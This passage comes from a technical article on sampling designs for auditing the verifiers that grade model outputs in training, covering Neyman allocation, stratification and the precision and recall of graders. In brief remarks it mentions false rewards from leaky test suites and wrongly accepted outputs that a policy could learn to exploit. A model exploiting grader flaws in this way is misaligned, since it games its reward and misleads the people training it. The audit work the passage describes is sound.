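If only precision matters, every label should go to an accepted output, because precision is calculated from accepted outputs alone. In the first pool, 400 labels on accepted outputs estimate precision to within 3.9 points, compared with 17.5 for the uniform audit. *Estimating Precisions for Multiple Binary Classifiers Under Limited Samples* (Tripathi, Jagannathan and Dhamodharaswamy) samples only the items that a classifier flags. For a 3-point margin, it needs 1,068 labels if nothing is known about the precision in advance, 385 if the precision is known to be at least 90%, and 278 if it is known to be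 at least 93%.

They also reuse labels when several classifiers flag many of the same items. To audit a second classifier, they keep the labelled items that both classifiers flag and add a fresh sample of the items that only the second one flags, in proportion to the sizes of the two groups. In their simulations, this reduced the number of new labels needed for the second classifier by a third on average. An auditor comparing two versions of a grader on the same pool could reuse labels in the same way.

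Someone who uses the grader to filter training data and only needs to know how many bad outputs get through can audit accepted outputs alone. Anyone who also needs recall or the false-positive rate needs to split the labels between accepted and rejected outputs.

### Neyman allocation

The standard rule for sharing a sample between groups is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate how many outputs in the pool are correct. With N₁ accepted and N₀ rejected outputs, and n₁ and n₀ labels, the variance of the estimate is

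V = N₁²S₁²/n₁ + N₀²S₀²/n₀,

where S₁ = √(P(1 − P)) and S₀ = √(F(1 − F)) are the standard deviations of correctness within the two groups, P is precision and F is the false omission rate. The proof in Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which for two groups gives

V × (n₁ + n₀) ≥ (N₁S₁ + N₀S₀)².

The right-hand side does not depend on the split. For a fixed number of labels, V is therefore smallest when the two sides are equal, which happens when

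n₁/n₀ = N₁S₁ / (N₀S₀).

Each group gets labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. A larger group needs more labels because an error in its estimated rate affects more outputs, and a more varied group needs more because each label is less informative about the rest.

In the first pool, N₁S₁ is 5,000 × 0.40 = 2,000 and N₀S₀ is 95,000 × 0.14 = 13,300, so the accepted group should get 13% of the 400 labels, or 52, and the rejected group the other 348. This split gives a margin of 1.5 points for the share of the pool that is correct, compared with 1.6 for a proportional split (20 and 380) and 1.9 for an even split. The same split is best for estimating the grader's overall accuracy, because the share of right verdicts in a group has the same standard deviation as the share of wrong ones.

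An even split does much better in Cochran's example, which estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. The 16 largest cities are in one group and the other 48 are in another. The standard error is 2.365 million people for a simple random sample, 1.372 million for a proportional split and 1.044 million for an even one. The large cities have about three times the standard deviation of the others but are a third as numerous, so the two factors cancel and an even split is close to optimal. In the audit, the accepted outputs also have about three times the standard deviation of the rejected ones, but there are only a nineteenth as many, so the factors don't cancel.

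If labels in the two groups cost different amounts, c₁ and c₀, the same argument gives

n₁/n₀ = (N₁S₁/√c₁) / (N₀S₀/√c₀).

This split gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget and the smallest budget for a required variance. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, part of the manual for a widely used statistics package, lists the formula as a standard option. Suppose an accepted output takes 12 minutes to check because its mistakes are subtle, while a rejected one takes 3. With 40 hours of work, the formula gives 46 accepted and 615 rejected outputs. Ignoring the difference in checking time would give 75 and 500. The margin for the share of correct outputs would be 1.20 points with the first split and 1.25 with the second, so rough guesses about labelling time are good enough.

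### The best split for recall

Recall is a ratio, so Neyman's rule for a total doesn't apply to it directly. But recall depends on the labels only through F/P, and the variance of the logarithm of that ratio has the same form as V. Write the odds of precision as Ω₁ = P/(1 − P) and the odds of the false omission rate as Ω₀ = F/(1 − F). The variance is then

1/(n₁Ω₁) + 1/(n₀Ω₀),

and the same inequality gives the best ratio of accepted to rejected labels:

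n₁/n₀ = √(Ω₀/Ω₁).

This is the main theorem of Shang and colleagues. In the first pool Ω₁ is 4 and Ω₀ is 0.0204, so the ratio is √(0.0204/4), or 1 to 14. Out of 400 labels, about 27 should go to accepted outputs and 373 to rejected ones:

margin for recall = 1.96 × 0.678 × 0.322 × √(1/(27 × 4) + 1/(373 × 0.0204)) = 0.160.

That is 16.0 points. A uniform audit that uses the known group sizes already gives 16.1.

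| Accepted / rejected labels | Margin for precision | Margin for recall | Wrong acceptances expected | Correct rejections expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 380 (uniform, group sizes known) | 17.5 points | 16.1 points | 4 | 7.6 |
| 27 / 373 (best for recall) | 15.1 | 16.0 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| 50 / 350 | 11.1 | 16.3 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 / 300 | 7.8 | 17.4 | 20 | 6 |
| 200 / 200 | 5.5 | 21.2 | 40 | 4 |
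| 400 / 0 | 3.9 | no estimate | 80 | 0 |

Sampling by verdict can greatly improve the estimate of precision, but it barely improves the estimate of recall when acceptances are rare. The uncertainty in recall comes from the few correct outputs among the rejections, and a uniform audit already takes 95% of its labels from rejections. Even if the auditor knew precision exactly and used all 400 labels on rejections, the margin of error for recall would be 15.0 points.

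Larger audits follow the same pattern. Estimating precision to within 5 points takes 246 labels if the auditor samples only accepted outputs, compared with about 4,900 in a uniform sample. Estimating recall to within 5 points takes about 4,120 labels with the best split and 4,140 with a uniform sample and known group sizes. To need far fewer labels for recall, the auditor would have to divide the rejected outputs into groups where correct answers are more and less common.

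The table also shows that the margin for recall depends little on the exact split near the optimum. Any number of accepted labels from 8 to 83 keeps that margin at 17 points or less, while the margin for precision falls from 28 points to 9 over the same range. Shang and colleagues find that the curve gets flatter as flagged items get rarer, so they recommend over-sampling the flagged group. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a Statistics Canada paper that tests its method on a business survey, contains a theorem guaranteeing a similar flat region for compromises between proportional and Neyman allocation.

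For the false-positive rate, the best ratio of accepted to rejected outputs is √(Ω₁/Ω₀), the inverse of the ratio for recall. In the late-training pool, where the grader accepts 95% of outputs, precision is 98% and half of the rejected outputs are correct, so the best split is 350 accepted and 50 rejected outputs. This gives a margin of 19 points, compared with 20 for a uniform sample with known group sizes and 24 for an even split. Here too, the rate with the widest margin depends on rare outputs in the larger group, which sampling by verdict cannot pick out.

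### Three classifiers at Yahoo Mail

Shang and colleagues used their theorem to plan regular checks of deployed email classifiers, with a target of 5 points for both precision and recall. Their uniform sample of 5,000 emails had missed that target for both. They calculated how many labels three of their classifiers would need to meet it. The over-sampling ratio in the table is the sampling rate for flagged emails divided by the rate for unflagged ones.

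| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged emails per 100 unflagged | 4.6 | 3.3 | 45.8 |
| Precision / recall | 79% / 67% | 86% / 56% | 90% / 66% |
| False omission rate | 1.8% | 2.2% | 21.2% |
| Over-sampling ratio used | 1.51 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| Flagged labels | 307 | 265 | 141 |
| Unflagged labels | 4,410 | 4,340 | 306 |
| Total labels | 4,717 | 4,605 | 447 |

The uniform sample of 5,000 was for Classifier 2. Even with the best split, this classifier needs 4,605 labels, 94% of them for unflagged emails. By the same formulas, a plain uniform sample would need about 7,700 labels to meet both the precision and recall targets. Using the known group sizes would reduce that to about 5,800, with precision now the harder target to meet, and over-sampling the flagged emails reduces it to 4,605. Over-sampling helps almost entirely by reducing the labels needed for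 precision, since recall alone would need about 4,700 in a uniform sample with known group sizes.

Auditing classifier 3 takes only a tenth as many labels, although its precision and recall are similar. About one in five of its unflagged emails belongs in the category, so labellers find missed emails quickly. The theorem gives an over-sampling ratio of 0.38 for this classifier, but Shang and colleagues never sample flagged emails at a lower rate than the rest. That choice adds few labels here, because the precision target alone requires almost 140 flagged emails.

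In their simulations, the intervals for precision and recall remained reliable even when flagged items were sampled at up to five times the rate of the others. Coverage stayed between 92.7% and 96.2% across four ways of building the intervals. One of the lowest coverage figures came from a design with about 100 flagged items, of which only ten were likely to be wrong.

### When precision and recall need different splits

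In the first pool, labelling 100 accepted outputs instead of 27 cuts the margin of error for precision from 15 points to 8 and adds 1.4 points to the margin for recall. Increasing the number to 200 cuts the precision margin by only 2.3 more points and adds another 3.8 points to the recall margin. A split of about 100 accepted and 300 rejected outputs is a sensible compromise unless the auditor has a strong reason to favour precision or recall.

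For a verifier used in training, the relative harm of the two errors could be such a reason. Rad and colleagues compared two verifiers that both had a Youden's index of 0.3. One accepted every correct program and 70% of wrong ones, while the other rejected every wrong program and 70% of correct ones. Training with the first ended with a lower score, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous.

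That would favour labelling more accepted outputs. Precision and the false-positive rate both depend mainly on accepted labels in this pool. An auditor who labels 100 accepted outputs can also expect to find about 20 wrong acceptances instead of five, and these may reveal a pattern that the policy could learn to exploit.

But the evidence is weak. The difference between the two conditions is about eight of the 594 test problems, averaged over five runs of one three-billion-parameter model. The result also goes against the paper's own theory of late training, in which errors eventually fall faster when there are no false negatives. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, so it may not have reached that stage. Rad and colleagues also flipped verdicts at random, so the same wrong program could pass on one attempt and fail on the next, whereas a test suite that misses the bug accepts the program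 every time.

Zhang (2026) studied this persistent kind of error in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* by training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing about a hundred extra tests per task. After 400 steps, the copy trained on the extra tests was only 0.20 points ahead on new tasks, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. Real false positives did little measurable harm in this setting, but the result covers only small models and short runs.

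The experiments therefore support at most a mild preference for labeling accepted outputs. That is enough to justify labeling 100 accepted outputs instead of 27, since the harm to recall is so small, but not an even split.

An auditor who wants a single target for training can use Youden's index, J, which Rad and colleagues recommend measuring early. Write R for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Applying Neyman's argument to J gives

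n₁/n₀ = [R(1 − R)/P + f(1 − f)/(1 − P)] × S₁ ÷ ([R(1 − R)/F + f(1 − f)/(1 − F)] × S₀).

The terms in square brackets measure how far J moves when precision or the false omission rate changes slightly. In the first pool, the best split for J is 31 accepted and 369 rejected outputs, close to the split for recall, because the false-positive rate is already known to within about a point. In the late-training pool, the best split is 346 accepted and 54 rejected, close to the split for the false-positive rate. The margins for J are about 16 and 20 points, so with 400 labels the auditor can tell that J is positive for both verifiers but can't measure it precisely.

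### Pilot samples and minimum sizes

All these formulas use precision and the false omission rate, which the auditor doesn't know before the audit. The auditor usually takes a small pilot sample first to get rough values for planning the rest of the audit.

Shang and colleagues use an earlier test of the same classifier in this way. They extend their theorem to allow for uncertainty in the earlier results and find that the best over-sampling ratio varies only from 1.821 to 1.823. But even their most uncertain case assumes the equivalent of 500 labelled flagged emails and about 15,000 unflagged ones, far more than an auditor with a budget of 400 would have.

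A split based on estimates from a small pilot can do worse than an equal split. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, compared the two for experiments with a treated and an untreated group. With a pilot of 20 people and normally distributed outcomes, the pilot-based split does worse whenever the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 people, the range is 0.81 to 1.23. Outcomes with occasional extreme values make the problem worse. In the ten completed experiments they examined, the two groups often had very similar standard deviations, so an equal split would probably have been better. The most promising remedies they simulated move the estimated split part of the way back towards equality.

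When acceptances are rare, a planned compromise such as 100 accepted and 300 rejected outputs is a safer fallback than an equal split, which is far from the optimum for recall. Most pilot errors also matter little, because splits within the flat region perform almost equally well. If the pilot has 50 outputs from each group, it already includes more accepted outputs than the best split for recall requires, so nearly all of the remaining 300 labels should go to rejected outputs, whatever the pilot finds.

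The danger is a pilot that finds no correct outputs among the rejected ones, which would happen in 36% of pilots with 50 rejected outputs from the first pool. The formula would then estimate the odds of the false omission rate as zero and assign no labels to the accepted group. Adding 0.5 to each group's counts of correct and incorrect outputs, or setting a minimum number of labels for each group in advance, avoids this.

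*Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (Wright, 2016) describes a simple way to divide the labels when each group has a minimum and maximum sample size. The auditor first gives each group its minimum, then assigns the remaining labels one at a time to whichever group's next label would reduce the variance most. Raising a group's sample from m − 1 to m reduces the variance of an estimated total by N²S²/((m − 1)m), where N is the group's size and S its standard deviation. A group that reaches its maximum gets no more labels. The maximum matters when acceptances are extremely rare, because Neyman's formula can assign a group more labels than it has outputs. If the grader accepted only 40 outputs, the auditor could label all of them and know the grader's precision exactly.

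Wright and Cochran both note that estimating a group's variance requires at least two sampled units from that group. An audit needs far more. To expect to find five wrongly accepted outputs, the auditor needs to label 25 accepted outputs if precision is 80% and 250 if it is 98%. To expect to find five wrongly rejected outputs when the false omission rate is 2%, the auditor needs to label 250 rejected outputs, which is another argument against the even split in the first pool.

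The auditor can keep the pilot labels if the pilot was a random sample from each group. Pooling them with the later labels introduces a slight bias, because the final sample sizes depend on what the pilot found. The auditor can avoid most of this bias by estimating each group's rate separately in the two stages and averaging the two estimates with weights fixed in advance.

A pilot also has to come from the current pool. If the auditor applied the split of 27 and 373 to the late-training pool, the 27 accepted outputs would more likely than not contain no mistakes, and the auditor would learn almost nothing about the false-positive rate. The change in the acceptance rate, which the auditor can see without any labels, is a sign that the old split no longer fits.

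Some information from before training may stay useful for longer. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with high counts tended to produce the most false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A pilot like this can help an auditor find the tasks prone to false rewards, even if it can't determine the split for later audits.

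### Allocation by true correctness

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a rule that looks similar but divides the labels differently. They want to know the accuracy of the model being judged, and they correct the judge's score using estimates of its error rates. Their groups are the truly correct and truly incorrect outputs, not the accepted and rejected ones. If m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled outputs in those groups, the best split is approximately

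m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √(false-positive rate / false-negative rate),

where p is the acceptance rate. The rule assumes that both error rates are small. To apply it, Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect outputs, estimate the two error rates, and keep the pilot size as a minimum for each group. They simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. With 200 labels, their rule gave shorter intervals for the model's accuracy than an even split.

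The rule works well when someone already has labelled outputs, such as an earlier human-checked test set, and only needs to choose how many of each kind to run through the judge. An auditor starting from an unlabelled pool cannot sample this way, because the labels are unknown until someone checks the outputs. For the first pool, the rule gives a sample of about 90 correct and 310 incorrect outputs. An auditor sampling uniformly would have to label about 1,500 outputs to find 90 correct ones. Taking them from the accepted group would be much quicker, but then the grader would have accepted every correct output in the sample, and the unweighted estimate of recall would be 100% regardless of the true recall.

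## When does it help to divide outputs further, by task type or difficulty?

In the first pool, the margin for recall depends mostly on the 1,900 correct outputs among the 95,000 rejections, and the verdict gives no clue to which ones they are. Suppose the auditor also runs a second, more lenient checker over the rejected outputs. It flags 5,000 of them as possibly correct, and 1,500 of those really are. The pool now has three strata:

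| Stratum | Outputs | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Rejected, flagged | 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% |
| Rejected, not flagged | 90,000 | 400 | 0.44% |

Most of the flags are wrong, but a flagged output is still nearly 70 times as likely to be correct as an unflagged one.

Take an audit of 100 accepted and 300 rejected outputs. Neyman allocation gives 83 of the 300 labels to flagged outputs and 217 to unflagged ones, because size times standard deviation is about 2,290 for the flagged stratum and 5,990 for the other. The variance of the estimated number of correct rejections is then

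5,000² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 83 + 90,000² × 0.0044 × 0.9956 / 217 ≈ 228,000,

compared with about 590,000 when the auditor ignores the flags. The margin for recall falls from 17.4 points to 11.0. Without the flags, the auditor would need about 850 labels to reach 11 points.

The weak point of this design is the unflagged stratum. The auditor should expect to find about 25 correct outputs among the 83 flagged ones but only one among the 217 unflagged ones, and that one would represent 415 in the estimate. In 38% of such audits, the unflagged sample would contain no correct outputs. Estimated recall would then be about 73%, with a margin of only 7 points, because the usual formula would treat the whole unflagged stratum as free of correct outputs. But finding none in 217 is compatible, at the 95% level, with about 1,230 correct outputs in that stratum, which would put recall at 59%. Webber's Bayesian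 interval avoids this overconfidence.

### Variation within and between strata

Let F be the share of correct outputs in a group, and divide the group into strata with shares Wₕ of its outputs and rates Fₕ. The variance of a single random label splits into two parts:

F(1 − F) = Σ Wₕ Fₕ(1 − Fₕ) + Σ Wₕ (Fₕ − F)².

The first part is the average variance within the strata, and the second is the variance between their rates. In a simple random sample, the number of labels from each stratum varies by chance, so both parts add to the error. Proportional allocation samples the same fraction of every stratum, which fixes the number of labels from each and removes the second part from the error.

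For the rejected outputs, the equation is 0.0196 = 0.0152 + 0.0044, so proportional allocation would reduce the variance by 22%. If the second checker had flagged outputs at random, both strata would have a rate of 2%, the second term would be zero, and dividing the outputs would not reduce the variance. Kumar and Raj (2016) similarly prove, in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, that if a classifier's accuracy is equal in every stratum, even the best allocation does no better than simple random sampling.

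Neyman allocation can remove a further amount, Σ Wₕ (Sₕ − S̄)², where Sₕ is the standard deviation in each stratum and S̄ is their average weighted by stratum size. In the example this amount is 0.0077, which brings the total reduction to 61%. Most of the benefit comes from sampling flagged outputs at a higher rate.

The rates in these formulas are false omission rates for strata of rejected outputs and precisions for strata of accepted ones. A feature that strongly affects the grader's false-negative rate can still make poor strata, because the false omission rate also depends on the share of all graded outputs, accepted and rejected, that are correct at each value of the feature.

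### Answer format

For graders that match answers by rule, the form of the answer is an obvious candidate for dividing outputs further. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured its effect without human labels by applying 43 kinds of rewrite, in 14 categories, to 4,990 reference answers. Most of the rewrites keep the mathematical meaning, so rejecting one is certainly an error, while accepting one of the others is an error because they change the meaning. Four widely used verifier set-ups, two of them configurations of the Math-Verify library, produced 307,420 verdicts on the rewritten answers.

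| Rewrite category | Verifier | Rewrites | Wrongly rejected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace and punctuation | Math-Verify, plain expressions | 15,704 | 50.0% | 49.2–50.8% |
| Whitespace and punctuation | Math-Verify, LaTeX | 15,704 | 37.2% | 36.5–38.0% |
| Whitespace and punctuation | String normaliser | 15,704 | 4.4% | 4.1–4.8% |
| Sets | Math-Verify, LaTeX | 634 | 37.5% | 33.9–41.4% |
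| Square roots | String normaliser | 404 | 35.1% | 30.7–39.9% |
| Square roots | Math-Verify, LaTeX | 404 | 0.2% | 0.0–1.4% |
| Unreduced fractions | Math-Verify, LaTeX | 2,062 | 0.0% | 0.0–0.2% |

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures that Xin counted against the LaTeX configuration. A full stop or a line break after the answer was often enough to cause a failure. An auditor can detect such features in every output with a short script, so stratifying by them takes almost no effort.

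The best strata depend on the grader. Separating answers with square roots would help an audit of the string normaliser but do almost nothing for the LaTeX configuration. The fourth verifier, which compares strings, then numbers, then symbolic expressions, failed to parse 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites and returned no verdict on them. It accepted all the others. If a training system treats a missing verdict as a rejection, outputs without a verdict should form their own stratum.

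Format can also matter for that verifier's accepted outputs. It tolerates a relative difference of 0.01%, so when Xin gave it answers that were off by one, it rejected all 1,081 with a reference answer below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a larger one. An auditor of this verifier should put accepted outputs with large numerical answers in a separate stratum.

The test results can help the auditor decide where to draw the boundaries between strata. But real models don't produce these rewrites at the rates in the test, so the auditor needs a pilot sample to decide how many labels each stratum should get.

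### Difficulty

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, judging without an answer key, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. They sampled 5,000 correct responses from each quarter for this comparison. The study tested language models as verifiers on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and defined a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of 15 models that each attempted it 64 times.

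The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems their own answers were more often wrong, so they rejected correct responses that disagreed with them. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of error in 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems. A verifier that has an answer key doesn't need to solve the problem, so the figures of 49.0% and 0.6% may not apply to it.

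Even with such a large difference, difficulty might not be a good basis for strata. Suppose a pool has 10,000 outputs on hard problems, 5% of them correct, and 10,000 on easy problems, 95% of them correct. The verifier rejects 80% of incorrect outputs in both groups.

| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs rejected | 245 of 500 | 57 of 9,500 |
| Incorrect outputs rejected | 7,600 of 9,500 | 400 of 500 |
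| False omission rate | 3.1% | 12.5% |

The false omission rate is four times as high for the easy problems, although the verifier rarely rejects correct answers to them. Dividing the rejected outputs by difficulty and using Neyman allocation would reduce the variance of the estimated number of correct answers among them by only 5%. The gain depends on these assumptions, so the auditor should compare false omission rates across difficulty levels in a pilot before dividing the outputs this way.

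Dividing accepted outputs by difficulty looks even less promising. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between difficulty and the share of incorrect responses that verifiers caught, except with two reasoning models, which caught a larger share on easier problems. The strength of the model that wrote the response mattered much more. If a pool combines outputs from several models or stages of training, the auditor could stratify by source.

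Without 15 other models' success rates, an auditor can use the number of attempts the grader accepted at each prompt as an imperfect measure of difficulty. A prompt with no accepted attempts may be too hard for the policy, or it may have a wrong answer key or an answer format that the grader can't read. Prompts with these grading problems are worth finding because most of their rejected attempts may be correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on different attempts at the same prompt, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, labelling all eight attempts at a prompt would give about as much information as 1.7 independent labels, so it is usually better to label one attempt at each of many prompts.

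### Task type, disagreement and test quality

Task type affects both kinds of error. The rule-based verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested had much lower recall on general science questions than on mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak language-model judge that applied scoring rubrics and was checked against a panel of stronger models. It wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical tasks and 19.8% on science tasks, and wrongly refused 6.8% of met criteria on medical tasks and 4.4% on science tasks. Task type is a natural first choice for dividing outputs because it is usually already recorded and people often want separate results for each type. But each type may still contain a mixture of formats and difficulties.

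Disagreement between checkers is a more direct sign of grading errors than task type or difficulty. In Xin's test, the two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent rewrites, and the rejection was wrong in every case. In a real pool, the acceptance may be wrong instead. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most of the responses that verifiers disagreed about were incorrect. Dividing outputs by disagreement can therefore help when auditing accepted outputs as well as rejected ones.

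Using a second checker to flag outputs works less well if it shares the first checker's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis of nine leading language-model judges whose errors overlapped so much that they were worth about two independent votes. If both checkers miss the same correct outputs, those outputs stay in the large unflagged stratum, where finding them requires reviewing many outputs. It is better to pair checkers of different kinds, such as a language model and a set of rules.

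For programming tasks, the auditor can divide accepted outputs by the quality of the tests, because false passes can be concentrated in a few tasks. In Zhang's study, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false passes. A separate stratum may also help for rejected outputs on tasks with machine-written tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an attempt to repair weak tests with a language model, in which 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

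### Measured savings

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (Gray, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) tests stratified sampling on a language model that finds paragraphs about wages in the Reserve Bank of Australia's notes of meetings with firms. At a score threshold of 0.9, the model selects only 7% of paragraphs, so a random sample of 600 would contain about 42 selected paragraphs. The researchers simulated a population of 400,000 paragraphs and compared random samples of 600 with samples of 60 from each of ten score bands. They weighted the results and repeated the comparison 1,000 times.

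| | True value | Spread, random sample | Spread, ten strata | Equivalent increase in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.950 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 5.9 times |
| Precision | 0.908 | 0.045 | 0.036 | 1.6 times |
| F1, which combines the two | 0.928 | 0.030 | 0.021 | 2.0 times |

The paper calls the spreads variances, but they must be standard deviations, because 42 paragraphs at a precision of 0.908 give a standard error of 0.045. The spread shrinks about as much as one would expect from labelling 60 high-scoring paragraphs instead of 42.

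The larger improvement in recall depends on the low-scoring strata containing almost no paragraphs about wages. The lowest band holds about 70% of the population but gets 60 labels, so each labeled paragraph represents about 4,700. A single paragraph about wages in that sample would lower estimated recall from 95% to about 81%. Gray and colleagues based the simulated rates on spot checks, in which low-scoring paragraphs were very rarely about wages. The gain would be smaller if the model gave low scores to even a small proportion of relevant paragraphs.

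Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated one image model's accuracy on a wide range of classification tasks. They divided the images for each task into ten strata using predictions of whether the model had classified them correctly. Stratification reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about ten on CIFAR-10 and about five on Stanford Cars, but saved nothing on Dmlab Frames, where predicted correctness was similar for right and wrong answers.

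Strata based on predicted correctness generally did better than strata based on the images' visual features. Predictions from a stronger model improved the results further. These findings agree with the variance formula, since similar-looking images can still have very different chances of a correct answer.

### Proportional or Neyman allocation?

With large strata, proportional allocation is never worse than a simple random sample of the same size, even if the strata are useless. Neyman allocation is at least as good as proportional allocation if the auditor knows the standard deviations, but it can be worse than either method if the auditor has to guess them. Fogliato and colleagues observed this on some tasks when they used a model's raw confidence to set the allocation. On Pascal VOC 2007, for example, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to the images where the model was most confident,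 although its accuracy on those images varied a lot. When they used a stronger model's confidence scores, adjusted to match observed accuracy, Neyman allocation consistently did at least as well as simple random sampling.

The recommended default, proportional allocation, suits estimates of accuracy or precision better than estimates of recall. Suppose a strict second checker divides 5,000 accepted outputs into 4,000 that are 95% correct and 1,000 that are 20% correct. With 100 labels, the margin of error for precision is 7.8 points for a simple random sample, 5.2 for proportional allocation and 5.0 for Neyman allocation. Neyman allocation requires guessing each group's accuracy in advance, and a gain of 0.2 points is little reason to risk a wrong guess. For recall, correct outputs are so rare among the rejected ones that proportional allocation misses most of the benefit of dividing them.

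The table shows how different splits of the 300 rejected labels affect the margin for recall. The last column assumes that the flags are useless and both strata have a false omission rate of 2%.

| Flagged / unflagged labels | Margin if flags work as expected | Margin if flags are useless |
|---|---|---|
| 16 / 284 (proportional) | 15.3 points | 17.4 points |
| 50 / 250 | 11.4 | 18.2 |
| 83 / 217 (Neyman) | 11.0 | 19.5 |
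| 150 / 150 (equal) | 12.0 | 23.3 |

A split of 50 and 250 gives most of the benefit and loses less than a point if the second checker is useless. It is a better choice than Neyman allocation for an auditor who has not tested the second checker.

Kumar and Raj compared the three kinds of allocation on large text and benchmark datasets, with 3,000 repetitions. They measured how many fewer labels stratification needed to estimate a classifier's accuracy with an average error of 1 point. For the Neyman results, they estimated the standard deviations from ten labels per stratum.

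| Dataset | Proportional | Equal | Neyman with a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV1 | 23% fewer | 58.5% fewer | about 59% fewer |
| Epsilon | 12.5% fewer | 16% fewer | 23% fewer |
| News20 | 16% fewer | 22% fewer | 27% fewer |

The figures for equal allocation on Epsilon are for strata of equal size, where equal and proportional allocation are the same. Equal allocation was worse than simple random sampling with every other way of forming the strata on that dataset. Kumar and Raj also tried updating the allocation after each small batch of labels, which reduced the variance by a further 5% to 18% compared with a single pilot.

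The gains from Neyman allocation can be modest even when the variances are known exactly. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, simulated 810 scenarios in which people check part of a machine-scored collection of documents. Stratifying helped most when the machine's average error differed between strata. Neyman allocation, calculated from the true variances, added a smaller gain when errors varied more in some strata than in others. When strata differed in neither way, stratifying did almost no harm.

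### The number of strata and their boundaries

Some features, such as task type, already divide the pool into groups, but with a score the auditor has to choose cut-offs, usually by the cumulative square-root rule. The auditor counts the outputs in narrow score bands, takes the square root of each count, adds up the square roots from the lowest band to the highest, and places the cut-offs so that each stratum gets an equal share of their total.

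Suppose a second model scores the 95,000 rejected outputs from 0 to 1:

| Score | Outputs | Square root | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 62,500 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 14,400 | 120 | 370 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 6,400 | 80 | 450 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 3,600 | 60 | 510 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 2,500 | 50 | 560 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 1,600 | 40 | 600 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 1,600 | 40 | 640 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 900 | 30 | 670 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 900 | 30 | 700 |
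| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 24 | 724 |

For three strata, the cut-offs should fall where the running total reaches about 241 and 483. The nearest band edges are 0.1 and 0.4, which give strata of 62,500, 24,400 and 8,100 outputs. Three strata of equal size would put both cut-offs below 0.2 and combine the most promising outputs with thousands of unpromising ones.

The rule assumes Neyman allocation and a score that closely follows the quantity of interest. A score is only a rough guide to whether an output is correct, so the rule is not guaranteed to be best. Kumar and Raj compared it with six alternatives, including equal-width bands, equal-sized strata and clustering, and no method was best on every dataset. Fogliato and colleagues prove that for proportional allocation the best strata minimise the variation in predicted correctness within each stratum, so they use k-means clustering, which groups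 similar values. In practice, the quality of the score matters more than the choice between these rules.

Some auditors want a grader's precision at every score cut-off, not just one. Sabharwal and Xue (2018), in *Adaptive Stratified Sampling for Precision-Recall Estimation*, use the results so far to choose each new cut-off to test, and use stratified sampling to pick the items that people label. On a dataset of 3.5 million items, they closely approximated the whole precision curve after estimating precision at 18 cut-offs, one-thirteenth as many as the best earlier methods required.

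Adding strata brings diminishing returns. Kumar and Raj tested between two and ten strata and found that the variance changed little once there were enough. When each stratum had a pilot, six or seven strata worked better than ten for small samples, because with more strata the pilot used more of the budget. An audit of rare correct outputs should use even fewer. In the example, the auditor expects to find only about 26 correct outputs among the rejections, so if there were ten strata, most would probably contain one or none. Two to four strata of rejected outputs are enough for an audit of a few hundred labels.

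The number of strata grows quickly as the auditor combines features. Five task types, four answer formats and three difficulty levels make 60 combinations, or 120 after separating accepted from rejected outputs. With 400 labels, each stratum would get about three. The auditor should merge small strata before drawing the sample, combining those with similar expected error rates even if their task types differ. Merging strata after sampling because their labels look alike would make the results seem more certain than they are. If the auditor has to merge them then to calculate a variance, each label should keep its original weight.

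### Separate estimates for each task type

Stratifying makes an overall estimate more precise, but it doesn't guarantee a useful estimate for each stratum. Suppose the first pool contains five equally large task types with the same error rates. Dividing the 400 labels equally gives each type 20 accepted and 60 rejected outputs. Even with the second checker's flags, the margins of error for each type would be about 17.5 points for precision and 25 for recall.

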